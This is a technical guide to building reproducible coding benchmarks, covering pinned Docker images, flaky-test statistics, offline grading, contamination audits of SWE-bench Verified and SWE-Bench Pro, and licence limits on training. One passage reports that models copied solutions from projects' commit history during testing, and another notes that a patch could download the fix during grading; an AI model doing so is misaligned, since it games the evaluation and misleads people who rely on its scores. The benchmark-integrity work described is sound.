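Four of the engineers reviewed 28 tasks built from the company's code, with two reviewers for each task. They accepted the boundaries of the reconstructed work in 94.6% of reviews, and the task description in all 52 reviews that got that far. As employees, they may have been inclined to approve. Still, builders who use published code could ask for the same kind of review when they write to maintainers. The developer who wrote a fix is well placed to notice when a hidden test requires a detail that nobody else could guess.

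## Building test environments that give the same verdict every time

A benchmark score depends on the libraries in the test environment, so changing one library can change the verdict on the same patch. Builders therefore have to pin the environment as carefully as the tasks, preferably when they collect the code, because old library versions get harder to install every year.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked how often researchers manage this. It covers 31 papers from November 2022 to November 2024 with benchmarks for three safety problems in language models: prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads), jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and hallucination. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each paper's example scripts within four hours, and the study kept the better result.

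Of the 31 papers, 24 supplied code. The code ran unmodified for 12 papers (39% of the 31), ran after repairs for nine and never ran for three. Chu and colleagues conclude that the other 61% of repositories need changes, which is too harsh because it counts the seven papers that supplied no code. The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine.

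Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library replaced the old commands for calling a model. Four repositories used the old commands without naming a library version, so a fresh installation fetched the new library and the code failed. One line giving the version number would have prevented these failures. Two other repositories mixed old and new commands, so no single version worked. One tester rewrote the calls by following OpenAI's migration guide, while the other wrote wrappers or altered the library's internals. Both got the code to run, but someone reading the scores would not know about either change. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs led to different scores.

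### From a commit to a tested image

A builder can prevent most of these problems by taking each task through the same steps:

1. Check out the base commit by its full identifier.
2. Write a lock file with the exact version and checksum of every library.
3. Build the container image.
4. Record the image's digest.
5. Run the tests on the unchanged snapshot, then again with the reference patch.
6. Repeat the test runs in fresh containers.
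7. Discard the task if the results differ between repetitions.

The lock file needs the most care. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, gives an example of a Dockerfile, the text file of instructions from which Docker builds an image. It names its base image only by tag, `python:3.11-slim`, and installs two libraries without version numbers. Two builds gave different digests. A corrected file names the base image by digest, specifies version 3.0.0 of the web library Flask and fixes the timestamps, and its two builds matched.

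This is still not enough for a benchmark. Flask brings in several other libraries, and the corrected file leaves their versions open, so a build next year could differ. For one task in the invented benchmark, the Dockerfile could look like this:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.9-slim@sha256:7c1e (shortened)
COPY notices /notices
COPY task.lock /tmp/task.lock
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --require-hashes -r /tmp/task.lock
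COPY snapshot /testbed
RUN pip install --no-deps --no-build-isolation -e /testbed
```

With `--require-hashes`, the installer pip rejects any package that is missing from the lock file or doesn't match the checksum recorded there. The last line installs the project itself, with two options that stop pip from downloading further libraries or the latest build tools, so the lock file has to include the build tools too.

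For a commit from 2021, the builders should choose library versions that existed in 2021. PyPI records when each file was uploaded, and some installers, such as uv, accept a cut-off date. This matters most for the 18 custom-licence tasks, because each user finishes building those images on their own machine.

Running the reference patch also tests the harness. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks failed with the reference patch in a home-made harness. The failures had five causes, three of which were entirely due to the new harness. Another seven failures arose partly because pytest, a common Python test runner, now gave some tests different names from those in SWE-bench's records. Without this check, the researchers would have blamed the AI models for failures on nearly half of the sample.

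An image can also build and start but still be wrong. Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvAgent* that a test suite may silently skip tests when an optional library is missing. Builders should therefore compare the tests that ran with the tests they expected to run, as well as check for failures.

*SWE-rebench V2* describes two problems that arose outside Python. In compiled languages such as C++, the harness has to recompile the project after applying a patch, or the tests will run the old program and reject a correct fix. In Scala projects, the order and names of tests in the printed output can vary between runs, so the harness reads results from a structured report file instead.

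Grading should also start from a clean container. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) copy only the system's code changes into a fresh container and restore the original test files, so cached files or altered settings from the system's working session cannot affect the verdict.

### Keeping an image or rebuilding it

Some builders publish only a Dockerfile and expect users to build the image. Solarin tried this with 2,000 GitHub repositories that had Dockerfiles, and 1,123 (56%) produced an image. Solarin built each of these twice with the same tools, and only 30 pairs (2.7%) were identical. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 pairs match. The remaining 884 still differed, often because of logs, caches, compiled files or unpinned versions.

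Many of these differences are harmless. A different timestamp in an installation log, for example, does not change a test result. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, distinguish three levels of success: the rebuilt image is identical to the original bit for bit, it contains the same software at the same versions, or the build merely finishes without an error. A benchmark rebuild should reach at least the second level, because an image that merely builds may give different verdicts.

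Keeping the finished image avoids the need to rebuild it. The 32,079 images of *SWE-rebench V2* take up 26.4 tebibytes, or about 0.9 gigabytes each, so 280 such images would need about 250 gigabytes. Malka and colleagues note that someone has to archive these large files and that an image normally works on only one type of processor. Builders should therefore store the Dockerfile, the lock file and copies of the packages with the image, in case someone has to rebuild it for other hardware.

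The digest matters because publishers replace images. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, checked the `latest` tag for 200 SWE-bench tasks and found that the publishers had uploaded new images for all of them in August 2026.

A test run from a stored image can still give different verdicts over time. It may fetch a web page that later disappears, so it needs a local copy of the page. It may also compare today's date with an expiry date written into the code. A tool such as libfaketime can give such a test a fixed date.

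### How many tasks survive the build

Most candidate tasks never get a working Docker image. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) started with about 50,000 pull requests in ten programming languages. A program read each project's configuration files and wrote a Dockerfile, but only about 2% of these automatic builds succeeded. Thirty expert annotators then read the error logs and fixed missing packages and version conflicts, which raised the share to about 8%, or 4,000 images.

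*BeyondSWE* uses an AI agent instead of fixed scripts to set up each test environment. The agent starts in an empty Ubuntu container and installs whatever is missing until the project's tests run. *BeyondSWE* then condenses the agent's command history into a Dockerfile, builds the image, runs the tests five times, and discards the task if any result varies.

For *SWE-rebench V2*, an agent had one attempt to write setup instructions for each of 21,692 repositories, working on the snapshot of the latest task. The builders reused those instructions for all older tasks from the same repository. This costs only about $0.09 per repository, but instructions that work for a 2025 snapshot may fail on one from 2019.

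In *Multi-Docker-Eval*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ten models, each of which had to build an environment and write a test that failed before the reference patch and passed after it.

| Source | Method | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Scripts, then 30 experts | About 50,000 pull requests | 2% at first, 8% after repairs |
| Chen and colleagues | Agent, five test runs | About 10,800 candidates for three task types | About 2,000 (19%) |
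| *SWE-rebench V2* | Agent, one attempt per repository | 583,809 pull requests | 41,349 (7%) with a test that the fix turns from fail to pass |
| Fu and colleagues | Ten models, each working through four cooperating agents | 334 issues from 40 repositories | 38% for the best model |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because each started from different repositories. Fu and colleagues chose small repositories with at least 1,000 stars, whereas *SWE-rebench V2* includes projects with as few as ten. In Fu and colleagues' study, an average of 36% of attempts ended because the image would not build. Success was highest for Go, at 54.5%, and lower for C++, Java and Rust, whose projects often depend on particular compilers and system libraries.

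Repeated attempts help a lot. *SWE-rebench V2* tested its agent on 103 tasks that already had a working setup. The best version succeeded on 27% of them with one attempt and 63% with ten. Ten attempts for each of the invented benchmark's 11 repositories would cost less than $10, so cost is no reason to stop at one attempt for a small benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues get a similar gain from a system that reads the error messages after each failed build and revises the Dockerfile. It produced working images for 43.5 of 54 repositories on average, compared with 23.5 for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code using the same models. They chose cheap, older models, such as GPT-4.1, so that strong model performance would not obscure weaknesses in the agents. Current models would probably do better with either approach, and should also raise the 2% and 7% yields in the table.

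A low yield skews the benchmark as well as shrinking it. Projects that install easily are more likely to survive, so those with unusual compilers or databases are under-represented. The datasheet should give the number of candidates lost at each step. For the invented benchmark, the builders started with 340 candidates. Twenty-two would not install, 11 had no test that went from fail to pass, and seven gave different results over five runs, which left the 300 collected tasks.

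### How many test runs are enough

*SWE-rebench V2* ran each task three times and dropped 970 of 33,049 tasks (2.9%) because their results changed between runs. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), an automatic pipeline for building similar benchmarks, builds each environment three times and runs the reference patch in three separate containers. Whether three or five runs are enough depends on how often a test fails by chance.

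Suppose a correct solution has a 2% chance of a false failure each time the harness grades it. If a system solves all 200 public tasks of the invented benchmark, one grading run gives 200 × 0.02 = 4 wrong verdicts on average, which costs the system two points. If the harness grades each patch three times and takes the majority, a verdict is wrong only when at least two runs fail:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012.

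Over 200 tasks, that is about 0.24 wrong verdicts.

Checking tasks before release is less effective at catching such rare failures. A task with a 2% false-failure rate has a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of passing five runs in a row. The table shows this probability for other rates.

| False failures per run | Passes three clean runs | Passes five clean runs | Passes 170 clean runs | Wrong verdicts in 200, one run | Wrong verdicts in 200, majority of three |
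|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 0% | 40 | 21 |
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 3% | 4 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 84% | 0.2 | 0.0006 |

Requiring five clean runs removes nearly all tasks that fail half the time, which a majority vote can't fix. The vote handles the rare failures that the clean runs miss, so builders should use both.

The figure of 170 runs comes from *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), which gives it as the number needed to be 95% sure that a test is not flaky for reasons other than test order. Even much longer checks can miss rare failures. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. By this formula, a test that fails once in 10,000 runs has less than a 10%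 chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs.

Other tests fail only if certain tests run before them. Repeating the suite in the same order will not reveal this, but the verdict will not change either as long as the harness keeps that order. Running tests in parallel to save time can change the order and cause these failures.

Some groups rerun a task until it passes. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that runs a failing reference patch up to ten times. A test that fails half of its runs would pass this check 99.9% of the time, so the pipeline can accept very unstable tasks.

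The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but two runs on the same overloaded machine may fail together, and then a majority vote helps less. The 2% is also pessimistic for a well-screened benchmark, where most tasks are stable and a few cause nearly all the flaky failures. In the invented benchmark, the three public tasks with a flaky test had all passed five clean runs, and the builders noticed them only when they graded the baseline system repeatedly. At 2% each, the three would together lower the score by an average of 0.06 tasks per grading.

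Grading a patch again does not reduce the randomness of the AI system that wrote it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. This variation is usually a bigger problem than flaky tests, and only running the system more times can reduce it.

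### Memory, processor and time limits

A machine's resources matter most while the AI system is working, because the system installs packages and runs programs itself. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports runs of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. When the software killed every container that exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. Without a limit, the rate was 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher.

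Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the changes in score were small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, the test became easier because the model could succeed with approaches that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large packages. The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each.

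Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each task's container and a higher limit at which the software kills the container. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb short peaks in use but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

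### Re-running old evaluations

Ding and colleagues tested whether verdicts stay the same when the environment changes. In October 2026 they reported two studies whose rules and predictions they had fixed before collecting the data.

The first concerned SWE-Bench Pro, whose original harness downloads missing packages during grading and has an option to switch the network off. Ding and colleagues took patches that the official evaluation had accepted and graded them again under three conditions, three times each. In the baseline, they imitated a network connection by supplying the packages a patch needed from a local copy. In the offline condition, the patch had only what the image contained. In the third, they restored the packages to see whether a rejected patch would pass again.

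Of 312 patches, 281 were suitable for comparison, and offline grading rejected none of them. But the offline option changed the setup for only 59 of the 281, which were for 25 Go tasks. The setup was the same for the other 222, which were for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript tasks.

Zero rejections in 59 patches does not prove that the rate is zero. If offline grading wrongly rejected a share *r* of such patches, the chance of seeing no rejections in 59 would be (1 − *r*)⁵⁹. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is 4.95%, so 4.95% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A true rate of 4% would still produce no rejections 9% of the time. Ding and colleagues wanted to test for a rate of 3%, and they would have needed 99 affected patches without a rejection to rule it out.

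The 4.95% limit is also valid only if the 59 patches are independent, but several solve the same task and tend to need the same packages. Counting tasks instead gives an upper limit of 11.3% on the share of tasks with a rejection. Another 13 Go patches dropped out before the comparison, and if all had been rejections, the limit for patches would be 27%. The result is reassuring about the 59 patches but is much weaker evidence about offline grading in general.

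A follow-up on 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive because of a rare crash. One reference patch failed one of its three baseline runs, which broke the study's rules. Two accepted patches failed an offline run with the same crash. The crash also occurred when all packages were present, so the missing network cannot fully explain it. Running each reference patch more than three times beforehand might have found the unstable task.

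The clearest losses came from a separate set of 11 Go tasks, which Ding and colleagues chose because their reference patches update a package. Offline grading rejected the reference patch on eight of them. One remedy, used in the training system Lego-RL, is to store every package that the reference patch needs in a cache inside the environment. When Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a cache, all 11 reference patches passed. But grading with the cache rejected 6 of 15 accepted patches from AI systems, and all six passed again once they had their own packages. On one task, patches from three models used versions of a small library that the reference patch does not need. These results show that a reference patch can pass in an environment that rejects other correct solutions, but not how often this happens, because the tasks were chosen to provoke it.

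The second study re-ran evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agent and uses SWE-bench results to judge the new versions. Ding and colleagues selected 1,929 evaluations, each testing one agent version's patch for one task. They ran each evaluation six times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of a processor, for a total of 11,574 runs.

Only two evaluations, both from one task in the documentation tool Sphinx, gave inconsistent results with four processors. They were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed with less processing power. Grading these patches was therefore much more stable than in the 2% example above, and far less sensitive to resources than running an AI system on Terminal-Bench.

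In 23 evaluations (1.19%), all six runs differed from the archived verdict. Seven of these followed a correction to the list of required tests, and nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the offline containers could not reach. The other seven, all on one Django task, had no clear cause. Those seven evaluations passed in all 42 runs on the first machine but failed in all 42 when a colleague repeated the whole study on a second. Repeated runs on one machine cannot reveal a result that depends on the machine, so builders should run every reference patch on at least two.

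Ding and colleagues then replaced the stored images with newly rebuilt ones for the same tasks, which changed 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts (0.83%). Eight of the 16 were for the astronomy library Astropy, where patches that had failed every time in the old images passed every time in the new ones. The old images had pytest 7.4.0 and the new ones had 7.1.2, which may explain the change, though Ding and colleagues did not test this by changing pytest alone.

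Version 5.0.2 of the SWE-bench harness found no usable results in any of the 6,006 archived logs, because it relies on marker lines that older versions did not write. After the researchers added the lines, all verdicts matched. Anyone who stores logs for later grading should therefore also record the harness version.

None of these changes altered the two conclusions that Ding and colleagues examined. The best version of the agent, which solved 100 of 200 tasks, stayed ahead of the runner-up, which solved 87, and the ranking of three variants of the system stayed the same. This is only limited evidence that such changes are harmless, because closing the gap between the top two versions would have taken at least 13 changed verdicts in the runner-up's favour. Two systems on a leaderboard may be only one or two tasks apart, in which case a changed image could decide their order.

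### Grading with or without a network

A harness with internet access can install the packages a patch needs, but its verdict then depends on websites that may change or disappear, and a patch could download the project's own fix while the tests run. A harness without access avoids both problems but can reject a correct patch that needs a package missing from the image.

| Grading setup | Advantage | Weakness |
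|---|---|---|
| Full network access | Any patch can install its packages | Results depend on outside sites, and a patch could fetch the fix |
| Network access to package sites only | Blocks the sites that host the fix | Packages can still change or disappear |
| No network, original image | Most stable | Failed 8 of 11 reference patches in the set chosen for package updates |
| No network, cache built from the reference patch | All 11 reference patches passed | Rejected 6 of 15 accepted patches |
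| No network, each patch's own packages downloaded beforehand | Recovered all six | Needs an extra step and more testing on wrong patches |

The second version of SWE-Bench Pro still grades with network access, while *SWE-rebench V2* installs everything in advance so that tests can run without downloads. The best compromise in the table is to download the packages each patch needs and then disconnect the container from the network. The download should leave out later releases of the project under repair, since these may contain the fix. Ding and colleagues have not yet shown that this method reliably keeps wrong patches from passing.

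The invented benchmark consists of small Python fixes, most of which need no new packages, so its builders grade offline. If a patch changes the project's list of requirements, the harness first downloads the listed packages from a stored copy of PyPI as it stood on the task's merge date.

To check the rule, the builders regrade the baseline system's 136 accepted patches with and without a network, and get the same verdicts. But only nine of the patches change the requirements. By the same calculation as for the 59 Go patches, nine unchanged verdicts rule out only rejection rates above 28% for such patches. The builders therefore report the result as covering nine patches rather than 136, and ask other groups for accepted patches that add packages.

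## Splits, training contamination and limits on use

A pinned image keeps the verdict on a patch stable, but it doesn't show whether the system worked out the fix or recalled it from training data. The answers to most public-code tasks have been on GitHub for months or years. To address this, builders can divide the tasks into splits, choose code that companies are less likely to train on, and replace old tasks with new ones.

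### What each split is for

| Split | Purpose | Who sees the tasks | What the datasheet should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Tuning prompts and scaffolds | Everyone | That scores on it do not count |
| Public test | Comparing systems in a way that others can repeat | Everyone | The release date, for comparison with models' training cutoffs |
| Private held-out | Checking whether public scores overstate ability | Only the builders | How often they run it, and what they report back |
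| Refreshed | Testing models on tasks newer than their training data | Everyone, after each update | The dates each edition covers |

The datasheet should state the rule for assigning tasks to splits and whether the builders chose it before seeing any scores. It should also give the seed for a random split, so that others can repeat the draw, or say whether a split by date uses the date of the issue or of the merged fix. The issue's date is safer, because a fix merged in May 2026 may close an issue from 2024 whose comments already sketch the solution.

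### Why a random split leaks

Suppose the builders of the invented benchmark had drawn their 80 held-out tasks at random from the 280. A snapshot contains the fixes merged before its base commit, so a public snapshot from 2025 would normally contain the fix for a held-out task from 2024. A held-out fix stays out of the public images only if every later task from the same repository is also held out. The expected number of such tasks per repository is about

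80/280 + (80/280)² + (80/280)³ + … = 0.4,

or 4.4 across 11 repositories. The public images would therefore contain the fixes for about 76 of the 80 held-out tasks, and anyone who trained a model on those images would be training on the answers.

A random split also lets familiarity with a repository carry over from one half to the other. For example, a team that adapts its scaffold to the unusual test commands of Django, SWE-bench's largest source, would gain on both halves.

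| How the builders divide the tasks | Held-out fixes in public snapshots | Familiarity with the projects | Protection from earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 76 of 80 | Carries over | None |
| By repository | None, apart from copied code | Does not carry over | None, since old tasks may be in training data |
| By date | None | Carries over | Yes, for models whose training data end before the split date |

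Date splits can still leak training data, because new projects reuse old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, around or after the models' training cutoffs. It flagged 68 to 82 repositories per model as probably memorised and put the share at about 15%, although the counts give 12% to 14%. The test uses a 5% significance level, so about 29 repositories would be flagged by chance alone. Subtracting those leaves about 7% to 9%, which is still enough to matter.

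### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez and colleagues found in 2023 that the difficulty of a SWE-bench task did not depend on its date, and *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) still cited this as a reason to think contamination had little effect. In the six months to February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the tests and a search for memorised answers.

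The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details of implementation. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
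- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them.
- The other seven (5.1%) had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found difficult, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and a system that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. But in a reply to OpenAI's post on Hacker News, SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press called Verified saturated at 93.9%. A system with that score fails only about 30 tasks, so it must pass at least 50 of the flawed ones. Some of these may be easier than the engineers thought, but a model that has memorised the developers' choices has an obvious advantage.

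OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the information that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI traced this information to Django's release notes, so removing SWE-bench from the training data would not have removed it.

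To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the description, reference patch and tests, and could vary its prompts over 15 turns. After each turn, another model rated how much new task-specific information the response contained. A further model checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in the strongest cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

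The three published examples differ in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identifier of a Django task. It reproduced the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change, which is hard to explain without memorisation.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of an issue title and recalled the two lines that the developers had added. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function. In that position they would reject some valid logins.
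- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The fix only deleted these lines, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy. This is good evidence that it knew the project, but weaker evidence that it knew the fix.

OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates this from a similar test, in which experts revealed each issue to the models piece by piece. On more than 65% of tasks, every model gave task-specific details that it had not yet been shown, and on more than 18% it recalled the patch or tests. The lower figure is the safer estimate, because a model that knows a project well can guess some details. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to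 53% for other files, so general familiarity accounts for much of the recall.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that has seen the fix can pass a faulty test that a capable model without that exposure would fail. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic instead screens several such benchmarks for memorised tasks and excludes those tasks from its headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). For its own benchmark, *SWE Atlas* reports similarity scores of only 0.08 to 0.16 between passing solutions and the developers' patches. These scores make word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could still have remembered a function name or the general approach.

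### SWE-Bench Pro and the copyleft argument

Deng and colleagues designed SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 to avoid such contamination. It has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 under copyleft licences | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 others under copyleft licences | Nothing; Deng and colleagues keep it for checking overfitting |
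| Commercial | 276 | 18 bought from startups | Scores only |

No repository appears in more than one set, and none should supply more than 100 tasks, so familiarity with a single project affects scores much less than in SWE-bench.

The copyleft licences are meant to keep the code out of training data. Deng and colleagues argue that companies readily train on permissively licensed code, whereas the GPL creates "legal barriers" to commercial use in training. Scale says on its website that the "viral" nature of these licences makes the code highly likely to be excluded from training data.

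Using copyleft code to limit contamination relies on a prediction that companies will avoid training on it. The GPL does not prohibit training, and the legal risk would shrink if courts generally accepted training as fair use. In a Hacker News thread, an anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on this at Google wrote that the company avoids restrictively licensed code as best it can. Another anonymous commenter, who claimed to be one of the benchmark's authors, called copyleft only "a best attempt at decontamination".

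OpenAI's February tests are better evidence that the licences limit contamination. The tests found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. But the benchmark was only months old, and its patches average 107 lines, about three times as many as in SWE-bench. Long patches are harder to reproduce from memory, even for a model that has trained on them, so the licences may explain only part of the result.

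One reason to doubt that the licences offer much protection is that some projects were not always copyleft. The company Teleport (2023) moved its main repository from Apache-2.0 to the AGPL in December 2023, and Element (2024) announced the same change for its chat program Element Web in September 2024. The task names on Harbor show that the public set includes tasks from both projects. If those tasks use code from before the change, a company that trained only on permissively licensed code could lawfully have included the same files.

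The other reason is that code is copied between repositories. *AgentSeal* presents an audit tool and reports a search for copies of all 731 public tasks. The search found text from the reference patches of 234 tasks (32%) in repositories other than the original. Some of these repositories are ordinary forks, and others may be copies of the benchmark itself, so the 32% does not measure contamination. The tool also found 12 tasks whose content overlapped with an index of code collections, which is stronger evidence of exposure but affects few tasks.

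*AgentSeal* also reports that 76 "source repositories" are probably in The Stack v2, a public training collection meant to exclude copyleft code. But the public set has only 11 source repositories, so the 76 must be a count of something else, perhaps tasks. The audit did not test whether any model had memorised a solution.

Copyleft is therefore best combined with other precautions. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, favours GPL projects, uses only pull requests from a six-month period and avoids very popular repositories. It still advises evaluators to use only pull requests merged after a model's training cutoff.

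### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Scores would rise as models improved even if copyleft had kept the tasks out of training data. Without comparisons, the rise could be due to better models, more contamination or easier test conditions.

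Test conditions explain a good part of it. The early scores come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Scale later allowed 250 turns and removed the cost limit, which changed the scores of the same models:

| Model | Public set, limited | Public set, 250 turns | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | – | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
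| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | – | 10.1% |

Scores also depend on the scaffold. The best model on Scale's public leaderboard scores 61.5%, well below 80.3%. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, runs all models with one scaffold to make the comparison fair, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because models had copied solutions from the projects' commit history during the test.

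The commercial set is the best evidence of how much models really improved, because its code was never public. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, reported in October 2026 that the best score on Scale's commercial leaderboard was 51.5%, up from 17.8% in the original paper. That is a gain of 34 points, compared with 36 on the public set (from 25.9% to 61.5%). Looser limits probably raised both, but memorised fixes can hardly explain the commercial gain. Contamination therefore does not seem to explain most of the rise on Scale's own leaderboard.

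A gap between the sets is harder to interpret. With the same limits, the four models in the table scored 3 to 10 points lower on the commercial set, perhaps because their training data included the public projects or because the startups' code is harder. The paper compares the commercial scores with the 250-turn public results, which makes GPT-5's gap look like 26 points. The held-out set would be a better control because Deng and colleagues built it to resemble the public one, but they do not publish its scores.

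### Refreshed benchmarks

A builder can also keep collecting new tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) describes a pipeline that mines GitHub for new Python tasks and a leaderboard that uses them. The team flags a model's score if it includes issues dated before the model's release. This cutoff is cautious, since training data normally end some months earlier. The team also runs every model five times with the same scaffold.

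DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of tasks from March and April 2025. The December 2024 version solved 35.2% and 21.9%, so the newer version's 4.5-point lead on SWE-bench Verified disappeared on the fresh tasks. All seven models in the comparison scored lower on the fresh tasks.

Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the older scores. It probably contributed to the difference in scores, but the fresh set probably also has more flawed tasks, because software filtered it, whereas people had removed unclear tasks from Verified. Comparing two sets made by the same pipeline is a better test. Of the 13 models tested on tasks from January and from March–April 2025, only GPT-4.1 declined noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%.

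Refreshing the benchmark changes its tasks, so scores from different months are not directly comparable and the maintainers have to rerun older models. Each edition also becomes more prone to contamination as companies release models trained on later data. Anyone reporting a score should always name the edition.

### Canary strings and passwords

A canary string is a long random piece of text that builders put in every file of a benchmark so that companies can find and remove those files from their training data. It can also show that this removal failed, because a model that can complete the string must have trained on a file that contains it.

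The method works less well for benchmarks built from public code. Builders can put the string in their task records but not in Django's repository, its release notes or other people's forks, where the fixes also appear. Adding it to the snapshots would change files that should match their commits. The string mainly protects what the builders wrote themselves, such as rewritten issues and new tests. OpenAI also recommends password protection. Researchers can easily open an encrypted archive if the password is on the download page, but automatic collectors can't read its contents.

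### Does "do not train" bind anyone?

According to the invented benchmark's datasheet, users should not train a model on tasks they will later use to test it. Most of the code comes under permissive licences, and the builders cannot withdraw permissions the projects' developers gave. A copyright owner can offer the same software under several licences, as Teleport explains, but the builders own only their descriptions, edits and metadata. They released these under CC-BY-4.0, which does not prohibit training. Recipients of code under version 3 of the GPL can also remove any further restriction that someone has added.

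A contract is stronger, because terms that users must accept before downloading can bind them. The terms do not bind someone who gets the same code from GitHub or a copy of the benchmark from another user, and a US court might hold that copyright law overrides the contract, as one did in the Bright Data case. In Europe, only the code's owners can opt it out of text and data mining. A ban works best when outsiders cannot get the code at all, as with SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set.

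For a public benchmark, the statement is therefore a request, but a useful one. Most developers want meaningful scores, and a clear request makes it easy to criticise a company that trains on the tasks and then advertises its score. It is also sensible that the statement only asks developers not to test on tasks they trained on, since a company can easily follow that rule. A general ban on training would go against common practice. Badertdinov and colleagues, for example, publish more than 21,000 tasks specifically for training.

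### Working with 200 public and 80 held-out tasks

The fixes for the invented benchmark's held-out tasks were merged between January and September 2026, after those for all the public tasks, so the public snapshots contain none of the held-out fixes. But nine of the 11 repositories supply tasks to both splits, so familiarity with those repositories carries over to the held-out tasks, and the builders note this in the datasheet. They considered holding out three whole repositories instead, but with so few projects, the held-out score would have depended too much on which three they chose.

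The benchmark has no development split because creating one would have shrunk the public split. The datasheet advises users to tune their scaffolds on another benchmark, such as SWE-bench's 225 development tasks, after checking that the two share no repositories.

The baseline system's held-out score of 42.5% is 8.5 points below its public score. The 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 200 + 0.425 × 0.575 / 80) ≈ 0.129,

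or about 13 points. The gap could therefore be due to chance, and the builders would need about 650 tasks, divided in the same proportion, to tell a gap of this size from zero. Even a real gap could mean that newer tasks are harder.

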